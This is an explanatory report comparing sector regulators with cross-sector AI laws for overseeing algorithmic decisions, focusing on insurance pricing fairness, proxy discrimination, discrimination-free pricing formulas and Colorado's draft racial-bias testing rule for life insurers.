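# Sector regulators and cross-sector AI laws as overseers of algorithmic decisions

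## Two ways to oversee a decision made by an algorithm

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes or materially influences. Insurers use such models to set premiums, lenders to approve or refuse loans, and employers to rank applicants. Landlords and hospitals also use them. Governments oversee these decisions in two main ways. One is through a sector regulator, a public body that supervises a single industry, such as a state insurance department or a bank supervisor, and deals with algorithms as part of that work. The other is through a cross-sector AI law, a statute that sets duties for AI or automated decisions in many industries. Policy writers often call this a horizontal law.

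If a woman in Denver asks for a car-insurance quote, applies for a loan and applies for a job in January 2027, and a model scores her each time, oversight by sector regulators involves three agencies. Colorado's insurance commissioner supervises the company that priced her policy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the rules against discrimination in lending and enforces them against the lenders in its jurisdiction. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), also federal, receives charges of discrimination in hiring. The EEOC fits the term "sector regulator" only loosely, because it covers one kind of decision in every industry and does not license employers.

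Under a cross-sector law, she would in principle have one overseer. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers employment, lending, insurance, housing, education, health care and public benefits, and the state attorney general enforces it. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026, as CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). But the act partly defers to sector-specific law. An insurer that falls under Colorado's separate statute on insurers' algorithms counts as compliant "in the practice of insurance", so the insurance commissioner would oversee her car quote. A lender that sends the notice required by federal credit law need not send a second one, provided the federal notice also meets Colorado's standard. The attorney general would still oversee her job application, even if the employer were an insurance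 company.

Most countries mix the two models. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gave an early description of the choice in February 2023. A government taking a horizontal approach writes one comprehensive regulation for the many impacts of AI, while a government taking a vertical approach writes separate rules for separate applications. Carnegie compared the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which leaned horizontal, with China's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, which leaned vertical. Each also had elements of the other approach. The EU draft left the precise requirements to standards bodies, national regulators and courts, and China's separate rules shared a single registry in which developers had to file their algorithms. Carnegie concluded that neither approach is fully sufficient on its own.

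Carnegie's "vertical" regulation applies to a type of technology, whereas a sector regulator oversees an industry. China's recommendation rule, for example, covers news feeds, price-setting and the workloads of delivery drivers. An insurance commissioner has authority only over insurance, usually under statutes older than the software. Carnegie warned that a rule written for one technology can fall behind that technology. The commissioner keeps the same power over prices when insurers change their models, although the commissioner's staff may not understand the new ones.

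Labels for whole countries leave out much of the variation within them. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) classifies the EU, Canada and Brazil as horizontal, with South Korea likely to join them, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Switzerland as "context-specific". Yet the US state of Colorado passed its first cross-sector AI law in 2024.

### How insurance supervision works

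In the United States, the states have supervised insurance for more than a century. *Insurance Regulation in the United States*, an article in the Florida State University Law Review, describes periodic proposals for federal intervention during that time. The states' basic tool is the licence, which an insurer needs from each state where it does business. The textbook chapter *Insurance Regulation* describes the purpose of licensing as control. Because a regulator can take away an insurer's right to sell policies, it can usually get the insurer to answer its questions.

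In a rate filing, the insurer sends the state insurance department its proposed prices, the wording of its policies (the "forms") and supporting statistics. Some states require approval before the insurer can charge the new rates, while others let it start charging them and the department can object afterwards. Department staff check the rates and forms against state law. When a model sets the price, the insurer must include some description of the model, though the amount of detail varies a lot.

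Departments also take complaints from policyholders and examine companies. Financial examinations check whether an insurer can pay its claims. Market conduct examinations check how it has treated its customers, which can include reviewing individual files. According to the insurance agents' association IIABA, states also regulate reserves, investments, unfair trade practices and the licensing of agents and adjusters.

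Filings and examinations offer a better chance than complaints of finding a pattern in an algorithm's decisions that no single customer could see. A complaint depends on someone noticing a problem. If the Denver applicant is quoted $1,900 and an otherwise identical driver is quoted $1,600, she sees only her own quote. A filing or an examination covers everyone the model priced, whether or not anyone complained.

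The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) exists to coordinate the states, since fifty different statutes would be hard on a company that sells nationwide. It dates from 1871, and its governing members are the chief insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and five territories. It drafts model laws, but it is an advisory body with no regulatory power, and each legislature decides what to adopt. According to *Insurance Regulation*, interest groups in each state get the models altered, and the resulting complexity discourages new insurers from entering the market.

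### Treatment, impact and proxies

Discrimination law protects a list of traits that varies by statute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. Two years later Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age, as well as income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A lender does this if it refuses a loan because the applicant is a woman, or if its model subtracts points for being female.

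Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected group produces a worse outcome for that group. The law firm Benesch illustrates it with *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case about a prison's minimum height and weight for staff. The rule kept out female applicants, and the Supreme Court found that it violated Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. Liability requires both a gap between groups and the lack of a legitimate justification, so an employer or lender can defend a rule by showing a real business need for it.

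Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment through a variable that predicts an outcome partly because it stands in for a protected trait. Suppose a state forbids insurers to price by sex, and an insurer's model finds that subscribers to a certain magazine have fewer crashes. Reading the magazine doesn't improve anyone's driving, but most subscribers are women, and women in the insurer's data crash less often, so the subscription lets the model price partly by sex. A surcharge for past crashes would also cost men more on average if they have had more crashes, which is a disparate impact. But past crashes help predict future ones even among men alone and among women alone, so they give the insurer information about risk beyond the driver's sex.

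An overseer who checks only whether "sex" or "race" is among a model's inputs will catch only the crudest disparate treatment. Insurance law adds its own term, "unfair discrimination", which many statutes tie to actuarial fairness, the principle that a premium should match the person's expected cost.

The law determines which of these concepts an overseer may act on, and U.S. law recently changed. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact, or the "effects test," from the Bureau's credit regulation, where it had been since 1977. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulation, had based the test on congressional reports rather than the words of the statute, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the statute allows such claims. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments and finalized the rule as proposed. Two organizations sued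 on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The regulation still seems to cover proxy discrimination, since Mondaq's legal commentary *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to focus on it and on disparate treatment. The commentary also advises them to keep some disparate-impact analysis because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still provide for liability.

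In employment, Title VII still prohibits disparate impact, but the EEOC has pulled back from enforcing that prohibition. A September 2025 memorandum told EEOC field offices to close their investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of that month, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII's disparate-impact framework, according to the National Law Review (July 2026). So if the hiring model in Denver screens out women for no good reason, the applicant can sue, but she cannot count on the EEOC to investigate.

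### The opening case for each model

The first argument for sector regulators is that they know their sectors. Gikay (2024) cites a 2019 submission to US regulators by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The Center argued that harm in consumer finance follows very different criteria from harm in health care, which is why governments have separate regulators for them. It concluded that one agency should not oversee all algorithmic decisions, just as nobody would put one agency in charge of all human decisions. This is a stronger argument against a single enforcer than against a single statute, since a legislature can write one law and leave each regulator to apply it. Sector regulators also have advantages that are harder to copy. An insurance department, for example, already receives insurers' rates, can inspect their files, and controls their licences.

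Park argues against horizontal law on grounds of cost. A uniform package makes every firm pay to prevent every harm it covers, even if the firm's system threatens only one of them. Credit-scoring software doesn't need rules on physical safety, for example, and a self-driving elevator doesn't need rules on fairness. This reasoning is correct, but the strength of the objection depends on how much the harms overlap, and for the Denver applicant they overlap a great deal. All three models could refuse her, or charge her more, because of wrong data or a proxy for her sex, so a shared duty to explain the outcome and correct the data would be useful for all of them. Park also objects that a horizontal law can duplicate or contradict what a sector regulator already requires, as with medical software that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. That objection does apply to insurance.

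Supporters of a cross-sector law begin their argument with that overlap. Under such a law, a person would have the same rights to notice, correction and human review when dealing with an insurer, a bank or an employer. The law would also cover firms that no regulator supervises closely. A warehouse that ranks job applicants, for example, does not file rates or undergo regular examinations. Carnegie also argued that overtaxed sector regulators may lack the capacity to take up a new technology at all, which leaves gaps.

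Insurers, banks and employers that use a system to make decisions about people are deployers, and the firm that built the system, often a different one, is the developer. A developer that sells one scoring tool to all three kinds of deployer may not need a licence from anyone, and a sector regulator may have to go through the deployer to learn how the tool behaves. A cross-sector law can put duties directly on the developer, as Colorado's does.

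Gikay favors the sectoral model but concedes that it has several faults. Two agencies can claim the same system or treat similar risks differently. He also thinks US privacy law, which has separate statutes for driver records, video rentals, credit reports and children's data, is not an example to follow. He proposes that regulators coordinate. The UK government's 2023 white paper set out five common principles, including fairness and transparency, for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors, with a central body to keep them consistent. Gikay objected that the regulators would at first have no statutory duty to apply the principles. A regulator could therefore do little to apply them and still be within the rules.

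### Three tests

The arguments for both approaches are plausible, so the comparison has to be based on how well each one performs. The criteria are whether an approach catches harm, resists regulatory capture, and can cope with general-purpose AI models.

The best evidence that an overseer catches harm is a changed outcome, such as a refund, a withdrawn rating plan, a penalty or a reversed refusal. Guidance documents and new duties are weak evidence until someone has used them. A record with no cases is ambiguous, because the overseer may have found nothing or may never have looked. Its resources help to show which is more likely. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the new act, assuming the work needs 0.4 of an extra full-time post. The act requires the attorney general to report each January, from 2028, how many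 actions the office has filed and how many firms it has given time to fix a violation. That requirement expires at the start of 2030, so there may be only two such reports.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a law is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Evidence of it would include final rules that match an industry's requests, exemptions without a public reason, and standards committees on which companies hold most of the seats. Gikay argues that having many regulators is safer than having one, because no single captured agency can then fail everybody. But the history of the NAIC's model laws suggests that having many regulators also gives interest groups many places to lobby. Carnegie saw the danger in how a horizontal law delegates detail, because if industry-dominated bodies write weak standards, the law itself becomes weak.

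A policy reversal after an election is different from one brought about by lenders, even if a credit applicant cannot tell them apart. When the CFPB changed its credit rule, it cited an April 2025 presidential order against disparate-impact liability. This is evidence that politics can influence a regulator, but it is not enough to show that lenders brought about the change.

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has many possible uses that its developer did not specify. An insurer might use it to summarize claims, and an employer might use it to rank résumés. Both ways of overseeing decisions assume that somebody can say what a system is for, which nobody can do in advance for these models. The EU had to add provisions for them to its AI Act while the draft was still under negotiation. Park took this as a sign that the original design had failed, but it could equally show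 that legislators noticed the problem in time. Better evidence would be whether an overseer can get information from the developer of the underlying model, whether the duties still apply if the developer never marketed the model for decisions about people, and how long it takes to amend the rules once they no longer fit.

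## What counts as a fair insurance price

An overseer can't catch harmful prices until somebody decides which prices are harmful. Insurers routinely charge people different amounts, and few people think they should stop altogether. For that reason, *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2023) uses "discriminate" in a neutral sense. Car insurers often charge young drivers more than older ones, but they charge redheads the same as people with brown hair, presumably because the two groups are equally risky. People disagree about which differences in cost insurers may pass on to customers.

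### Expected loss as the standard

The insurance industry usually treats the actuarially fair premium as the fair price. This premium equals the customer's expected loss given what the insurer knows about the customer. *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, by Heras, Pradier and Teira, gives the example of a policy with an 81% chance of paying nothing, an 18% chance of paying 50 and a 1% chance of paying 100. The expected payment is 9 + 1 = 10, so the fair premium is 10. In practice the insurer adds its expenses and the cost of its capital.

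The fair premium is E(Y | x), the average loss Y among people who share the characteristics x that the insurer has on file. A driver's fair premium can therefore differ between an insurer that knows only her age and one that also knows her mileage.

US rate regulation builds on this idea. The NAIC's model rating law requires that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate overcharges customers, and an inadequate one may leave the insurer unable to pay claims. Under the model law's definition, quoted by Frees and Huang, rates are unfairly discriminatory when price differences between customers do not "reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses", with some leeway for what is practical. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a US professional body, likewise accepts a rate if it is an actuarially sound estimate of the expected future costs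 of an individual risk transfer.

Unfair discrimination in insurance differs from the everyday meaning of discrimination. A price gap between men and women is fair if their costs differ by the same amount. Charging them the same price despite a real difference in cost could even count as unfair discrimination. In the early nineteenth century, people who worried about unfair rates were instead concerned that rich and powerful customers could bargain for less than their risk warranted.

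The recent practice of price optimization raises a similar worry. An insurer estimates how likely each customer is to shop around and charges more to those who will probably stay, so two customers with the same expected loss can pay different premiums. Many US state regulators have banned the practice in personal insurance, and the expected-loss standard gives them a clear reason to.

### The case for pricing by risk, and the case against

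Suppose half of an insurer's drivers cost it 300 a year each, the other half cost it 700, and it charges everyone 500. The cheaper drivers have a reason to buy less cover, or to move to a rival that can identify them and offers them 350. Once they leave, the insurer collects 500 from customers who cost 700, so it has to raise its price. Economists call this adverse selection. It can happen because customers know their own risk better than the insurer does, or because a rival insurer knows it better. In the worst case, the price keeps rising and people keep leaving until the market collapses.

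Risk-based prices also reward caution, as when a fire insurer gives a discount for sprinklers. They avoid cross-subsidy, so nobody pays for someone else's higher risk. Frees and Huang cite Blackmon and Zeckhauser's 1991 study of Massachusetts car insurance, which documented the damage from holding rates down, both overall and for high-risk drivers.

Adverse selection is a good reason for a single insurer not to abandon risk pricing on its own. It is a weaker objection to a law that binds every insurer, especially where drivers have to buy cover. The argument that surcharges encourage people to reduce their risk applies only to factors they can change. It supports a surcharge for a fast car, which may persuade someone to buy a slower one, but not a surcharge for being born male.

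The main argument on the other side is solidarity, the idea that members of a pool should share losses regardless of who causes them. Barry's *Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness* (2020) traces how this idea lost influence. Insurers originally assumed that individual hazards were unknown and that they could measure risk only in the aggregate. The proceedings of the Casualty Actuarial Society show that, over the twentieth century, actuaries came to see fairness as matching each premium to the individual's risk. Solidarity still has strong support where people regard the cover as a necessity. Many countries guarantee everyone some health care, while most people treat life insurance as an ordinary purchase.

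A second objection is that people do not choose many of their risks. Frees and Huang include control among the features that make a rating variable more or less acceptable. They also consider whether the trait changes over a lifetime, whether it causes losses or only correlates with them, whether insurers used it in the past to exclude a disadvantaged group, and whether using it would discourage something valuable. For example, US laws stop insurers from charging victims of intimate partner violence more, because victims might otherwise avoid doctors and the police. These considerations often conflict. A gene for Huntington's disease, for instance, predicts early death very well, but nobody chooses it.

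The third objection is that an individual has no single expected loss. An insurer estimates the loss by putting the person in a class, and the estimate depends on the class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Heras and colleagues show how it undermined early life insurance. Between 1662 and 1769, scholars published more and more mortality tables for different European populations, and the tables disagreed badly. A 20-year-old could expect to live 19 more years by one table and 40 more by another. The price of an annuity (a yearly income for life) for that person varied by 60%, yet each price was "actuarially fair" by its own table. Modern data are much better, but an insurer still chooses which characteristics to record and how finely to divide them.

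*A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (Heras and colleagues, 2024) defends a version of an older standard that avoids the problem. The seventeenth-century French jurist Jean Domat considered an insurance contract fair if both parties were equally uncertain about the event and neither was hiding anything. The standard is awkward for insurers that use large data sets, since the insurer may know things about a customer's risk that the customer does not.

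Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, asks in what sense matching premiums to expected losses is about fairness. An insurance pool is a cooperative arrangement, so how its members should share the gains and burdens is a separate question. A middle position seems the most defensible. *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting* argues for one in which insurers may generally classify by risk, but the law may require specific exceptions when other important social goods are at stake.

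### Europe's ban on sex-based premiums

Hardy (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, describes Tom and Jane, who have identical careers and retire at 65 with $1 million each in a pension fund. They use the money to buy pensions for life, which pay Tom $6,500 a month and Jane $5,000. Women live longer on average, so an insurer that prices by sex expects to pay Jane for more months.

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) that an employer's pension plan cannot pay women less per month than men who made the same contributions. The decision rests on employment law, so it does not apply to insurance that people buy for themselves. Most US states still let car insurers use sex to set prices.

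A 2004 EU directive required equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services, with an exception for insurance. In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exception in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats. The ruling covers every line of insurance. The industry called the ruling unfair, which makes sense if fairness means equal prices for equal risks.

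*Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) expresses the requirement as π(x, man) = π(x, woman) for every x, where π is the premium and x is everything else about the customer. This rules out direct discrimination, but the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". For example, men tend to drive cars with bigger engines, but engine size may also affect claims for reasons unrelated to the driver's sex.

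Frees and Huang describe a study of car insurance by Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2016), which found that when sex was removed from the pricing model, the remaining variables largely acted as proxies for it. These proxies worked less well for younger and older drivers. For most drivers, then, a ban on using sex may change prices less than its wording suggests.

Frees and Huang analyzed 4,624 Australian car-insurance claims. Women's claims were smaller on average, and a model that used the car's value and the driver's age fitted the data markedly worse than one that also used sex. They then used the other variables in the file to estimate each policyholder's probability of being female. Adding that probability to the model without sex significantly improved the fit. Some of the variables behind the estimate didn't help predict claim sizes on their own, but they became useful because they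 helped predict sex.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that modern algorithms will tend to discriminate by proxy without anyone intending it. Training adjusts a machine-learning model to reduce prediction errors, so a model that cannot use sex gives weight to stand-ins, such as a subscription to a magazine that mostly women read. When there are thousands of variables, the insurer may not notice. Prince's slides for state legislators, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), give the example of Facebook "likes", which could help a life insurer predict mortality because they reveal race.

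Deleting the suspicious variables is unsatisfactory because many of them also predict losses for legitimate reasons. Smoking, for example, correlates with sex but also damages health. The Commission's test of whether a variable is a true risk factor has the same weakness. Engine size may well pass, but a model that omits sex will charge for engine size partly because of its own effect on losses and partly because of the sex of the people who buy big engines. The insurer needs a way to separate these two effects.

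### A price that averages the trait out

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, proposed such a method. Let x stand for the permitted characteristics and d for the protected group. The insurer first estimates m(x, d), the expected loss of a person with characteristics x in group d, and so uses the protected trait openly at this stage. It then averages over the groups:

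price(x) = sum over d of w(d) × m(x, d)

The weights w(d) add up to one and do not depend on x. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), by the same researchers, describes each group's share of the whole portfolio as the most natural choice of weight.

An insurer that ignores the group also charges an average of m(x, d), but it weights each group by its share among people with that x. If most people with big engines are men, the price for a big engine will mostly reflect men's expected loss. The formula prevents this by using the same weights for every engine size.

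Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of customers in two areas, U and V. Group A makes up 80% of the customers in U and 20% in V, and everyone else is in group B, so each group is half of all customers. In U, the expected yearly loss is 400 for a member of A and 600 for a member of B. In V, it is 500 for A and 700 for B. The expected loss is therefore 100 higher in V than in U for each group, and 200 higher for B than for A in each area.

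If the insurer ignores the group, its price is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = 440 in U and 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 700 = 660 in V. The prices differ by 220, although moving from U to V adds only 100 to anyone's expected loss. The other 120 comes from V's larger share of group B. The formula weights each group by one half in both areas, which gives prices of 500 in U and 600 in V, a difference of 100.

The four prices in each row below average 550 across the portfolio, so the insurer's total income is the same in every row. The last column is B's average premium minus A's.

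| How the insurer sets the price | A in U | B in U | A in V | B in V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group | 400 | 600 | 500 | 700 | 260 |
| Ignores group | 440 | 440 | 660 | 660 | 132 |
| Averages group out | 500 | 500 | 600 | 600 | 60 |
| Charges everyone the same | 550 | 550 | 550 | 550 | 0 |

When the insurer ignores group membership, A pays 0.8 × 440 + 0.2 × 660 = 484 on average and B pays 616, a gap of 132. The formula reduces the gap to 60. Members of B still pay more on average because more of them live in V, where losses are higher for both groups.

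*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a definition. It compares two insurers whose customers have the same expected losses for each combination of area and group. The insurers also have the same overall share of customers in each group and in each area, and differ only in how the groups are spread across the areas. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it gives both insurers the same prices. Ignoring the group fails this test, because a second insurer with equal numbers of A and B in each area would charge 500 in U, while the first charges 440 for the same cover. The formula gives 500 at both.

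According to *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026), proxy discrimination arises only when group membership affects the expected loss and the other characteristics also carry information about group membership. If groups A and B cost the same to insure within each area, or were spread evenly across the areas, ignoring group membership would do no harm.

Both conditions can hold in real portfolios. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* summarizes the four researchers' analysis of data from a motor insurer. They found that standard pricing models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices.

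According to *Insurance Pricing* (Richman, 2023), the formula works with any type of pricing model. The insurer also does not need to know which group an applicant belongs to, since the final price depends only on x. But estimating m(x, d) requires group data on at least some past customers. This is a serious obstacle because insurers often hold no data on race or ethnicity, for legal or commercial reasons. Some avoid collecting it so that nobody can accuse them of using it. A law that bars insurers from holding any data on race therefore makes it much harder to find or remove the influence of race on their prices.

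There are ways around the obstacle. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to collect and disclose data on membership in protected classes. Frees and Huang mention trusted third parties that would hold the data for insurers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the formula to data on group membership altered to protect privacy.

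Competition may also make these prices unaffordable for a careful insurer unless a regulator or a statute imposes them on its competitors too. Suppose one insurer adopts the formula while a rival continues to ignore the group. Customers in U leave for the rival, which charges them 440 instead of 500. Customers in V switch to the first insurer, which charges them 600 instead of 660 and loses 60 on each of them.

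The formula may also conflict with the American definition of unfair discrimination. An insurance department that looks only at claims by area will see average losses of 440 and 660, a difference that prices of 500 and 600 do not fully reflect. The insurer could reply that the relevant difference is the 100 that remains when group is held constant, but the model law's wording does not settle which comparison is correct.

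### Criteria that cannot all hold

Removing proxy effects is one of several mathematical criteria for fair pricing. Another is demographic parity, which *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* defines as the premium being statistically independent of the protected trait, so that every group faces the same distribution of prices. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) tests a weaker version that requires only average premiums to match across groups.

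In the example, an insurer that prices by area alone can satisfy either version only by charging everyone 550. Members of A in U then pay 150 more than their expected loss, and members of B in V pay 150 less. Ireland's private health insurers similarly charge everyone on the same plan the same premium, whatever their health. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* warns that this depends on an effective risk equalization scheme, which compensates insurers whose customers are more expensive.

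*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) rejects demographic parity for personalized premiums wherever groups differ in average risk. It appeals to Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, and adds that nobody can require private insurers to charge a uniform price. The Irish system is evidence against the claim about uniform prices, at least for health insurance. The appeal to Aristotle depends on whether "like" means alike in expected loss, which supporters of solidarity dispute.

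An insurer could also equalize the averages without a flat price, by adding 30 to the formula price for every member of A and subtracting 30 for every member of B. Both groups would then pay 550 on average. But two neighbors in U would pay 530 and 470 because of their group, which is the direct discrimination the law was meant to forbid. Lindholm and colleagues found the same difficulty in more complex methods that transform a model's inputs or outputs to achieve parity. The transformation depends on the customer's protected trait, so it is unclear whether the result is free of discrimination. The transformation would also differ between insurers, because each has a different mix of customers.

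*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) compares proxy discrimination with conditional demographic parity, which requires equal prices across groups among people with the same accepted risk factors. If area is an accepted risk factor, prices of 440 and 660 meet this standard because people in the same area pay the same price, even though these are the prices that include the proxy effect. A regulator who tests for conditional parity would therefore approve a tariff that one who tests for proxy discrimination would reject.

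Predictive parity requires that, among people who pay the same premium, losses do not depend on the group. Every tariff in the example that charges neighbors the same price fails. Among customers in U who pay 500, members of A cost the insurer 400 on average and members of B cost 600. Only prices that use group membership directly pass, and European law forbids those prices when the group is defined by sex.

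These conflicts can arise with other numbers too. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues constructed a price that avoids proxy discrimination but fails demographic parity, predictive parity and equalized odds, which compares the prices of people who turned out to have the same losses. In a 2024 article, they showed that, conversely, a price can satisfy demographic parity and still involve proxy discrimination.

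Removing a proxy can even widen the price gap between groups. Suppose that, in the same population, expected losses are 600 for A and 400 for B in U, and 900 for A and 700 for B in V. An insurer that ignores group membership charges 560 in U and 740 in V, so B pays 108 more than A on average. The formula gives prices of 500 and 800, which widens the gap to 180 because B's lower losses no longer hold down the price in V, where most of B's members live. Anyone who expects removing proxies to help disadvantaged groups should first check the direction of the effect.

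Researchers have recently begun to measure the trade-offs instead of looking for one correct criterion. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, separate three decisions in building a tariff. The insurer sorts customers into classes, averages the expected costs within each class, and may then shift money between classes. The paper compares the resulting tariffs on how far premiums depart from individual risk, how much the mix of protected groups varies between classes, and how the averaging and shifting change each group's average premium.

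They prove that the classes can be only so similar in their mix of groups if every customer is to pay exactly the price of their own risk. If the classes are more similar than that, some mispricing is unavoidable. The example is an extreme case because each of its four risk levels belongs to a single group, so exact prices need four classes that separate A from B completely. A single class at 550 does not separate the groups, but it misprices everyone by 50 or 150. Hansen and colleagues also found that the mix of groups is not enough to determine how much mispricing is needed to help a group. Two ways of sorting customers can score the same on this mix and still require very different amounts of mispricing to reach the same target for group premiums.

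The framework allows the insurer's customers to differ from the population that a regulator cares about. The choice of population also matters for the averaging formula. If A were 30% of a state's drivers instead of half, and the regulator required the state's proportions as weights, the prices in the example would rise from 500 and 600 to 540 and 640. The insurer would then collect more than its expected losses and have to lower all its prices to compensate.

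Most of these examples involve one protected trait, but anti-discrimination laws usually list more. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) presents a method for handling several traits together using a barycenter, a kind of average of probability distributions. Someone still has to decide which traits belong on the list.

### What a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" leaves open

Suppose a legislature forbids algorithmic discrimination in every industry but barely defines it. Four people could then disagree about the example insurer's prices, 440 in U and 660 in V, and all say they were applying the ban. The insurer can argue that its model never used group membership and that neighbors pay the same. Someone who thinks discrimination means using proxies would demand 500 in U and 600 in V. Someone who thinks it means unequal results would demand 550 for everyone, and an insurance commissioner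 might object that a flat price ignores real differences in expected loss.

Banning only "unjustified" price differences leaves open what counts as a justification. An insurer will say that expected loss justifies a price difference. Whether that is enough depends on whether the estimate of loss may include what a postcode reveals about race, and whether the size of the remaining price gap matters legally. An employer ranking job applicants would face a similar question, but would have to justify its ranking by performance at work.

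Sector regulators can also leave fairness undefined. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports that Huang, who co-wrote the survey with Frees, criticised draft rules in Colorado and New York. Both drafts required insurers to run quantitative tests for proxies, but neither defined the fairness that the tests were supposed to establish. The actuaries' code of conduct does not give insurers a definition either. Actuaries are expected to act "fairly", but the Society of Actuaries' *Challenges and Opportunities with Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Life Insurance Processes* points out that the code does not define the word.

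Huang recommends agreeing on a standard before choosing a statistical test. Each test already contains a standard, so an official who picks a test for convenience also decides which of the insurer's customers will pay more. Frees and Huang do not think actuaries should make that decision. They want actuaries to calculate the cost of each option, and lawyers, economists, government, industry and consumer advocates to help choose between them.

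## How insurance regulators test for racial bias

Colorado offers a practical case for Huang's advice to agree on a standard before choosing a test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), better known as Senate Bill 21-169, requires the insurance commissioner to write rules on testing insurers' algorithms, and the state's newer cross-sector law defers to it. In 2023 the commissioner's staff published a draft test for life insurers, specifying regressions and cutoffs. Colorado had not adopted the draft by June 2026, but it is detailed enough to work out which insurers would pass.

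### What the Colorado statute forbids

The act covers external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership, and any algorithm or predictive model that uses them. *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), in the Colorado Revised Statutes, sets three conditions for unfair discrimination. The data or model must correlate with race or another protected trait, its use must result in "a disproportionately negative outcome" for the group, and that outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs.

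The third part brings in actuarial fairness. If poor credit predicts early death and is more common in one group, that group can pay more on average without a violation, as long as the extra premium is in line with the extra losses. The wording does not specify how to measure this. In the earlier two-area example, the insurer that ignored group membership charged members of B more on average, but by less than their extra cost, so it could argue that the outcome was well within the correlation with losses. A critic could answer that the price in area V still included a proxy effect.

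The legislature also limited what the commissioner may demand. Insurers need only show "to the extent practicable" that they have tested their models, and the commissioner must consider whether the rules threaten any insurer's solvency. Nobody has to ask applicants for their race. Traditional underwriting factors such as medical history are exempt from testing unless a model combines them with external data. That exception may cover many models, because Carlton Fields' *Colorado Holds Second Stakeholder Meeting* reports that state officials believed insurers were already combining the two, and expected every data point in such models to be tested.

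### The draft test, step by step

The Colorado Division of Insurance released its draft regulation, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, in late September 2023. It accepted comments until October 26, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The test covers only race and ethnicity, although the act also protects religion, sex, disability and other traits. The consulting firm Milliman explains in *Protecting consumers* (2024) that the test is limited in this way because a statistical method exists for inferring race from data that insurers already hold.

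The insurer first uses that method, BIFSG, on everyone who has applied since it began using external data. It sorts them into four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander (API) and White.

It then looks at approvals, using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome:

log(odds of approval) = constant + b₁ × Hispanic + b₂ × Black + b₃ × API + controls

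Each group variable is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, so White applicants are the comparison group. The insurer may control for policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays at death), age, gender and tobacco use. Each group's coefficient has a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true gap were zero. If the p-value is 0.05 or more, testing stops for that group. If it is below 0.05, the insurer converts the coefficient into percentage points, and testing stops if the gap in approval rates is smaller than five points.

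For premiums, the insurer runs a linear regression on the price per $1,000 of face amount, with the same permitted controls and the same p-value cutoff. The p-value is for the difference from White customers, but the draft measures the 5% size cutoff against the average for all policies. Suppose 70% of customers are White and pay $2.00 per $1,000, and 30% are Hispanic and pay $2.12, which is 6% more. The overall average is about $2.04, and $2.12 is only 4.1% above it, so testing stops. The larger a group is, the more its own high premiums raise the overall average, which makes the 5% cutoff harder to reach.

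An insurer that reaches either size cutoff must find the variable responsible. It runs two more regressions on the same outcome with all its external and traditional variables, first without race and then with it. If the coefficient of an external variable shows "any difference" between the two, the variable and the model that uses it count as unfairly discriminatory. The insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to fix the problem, and test again if necessary to show that the fix worked.

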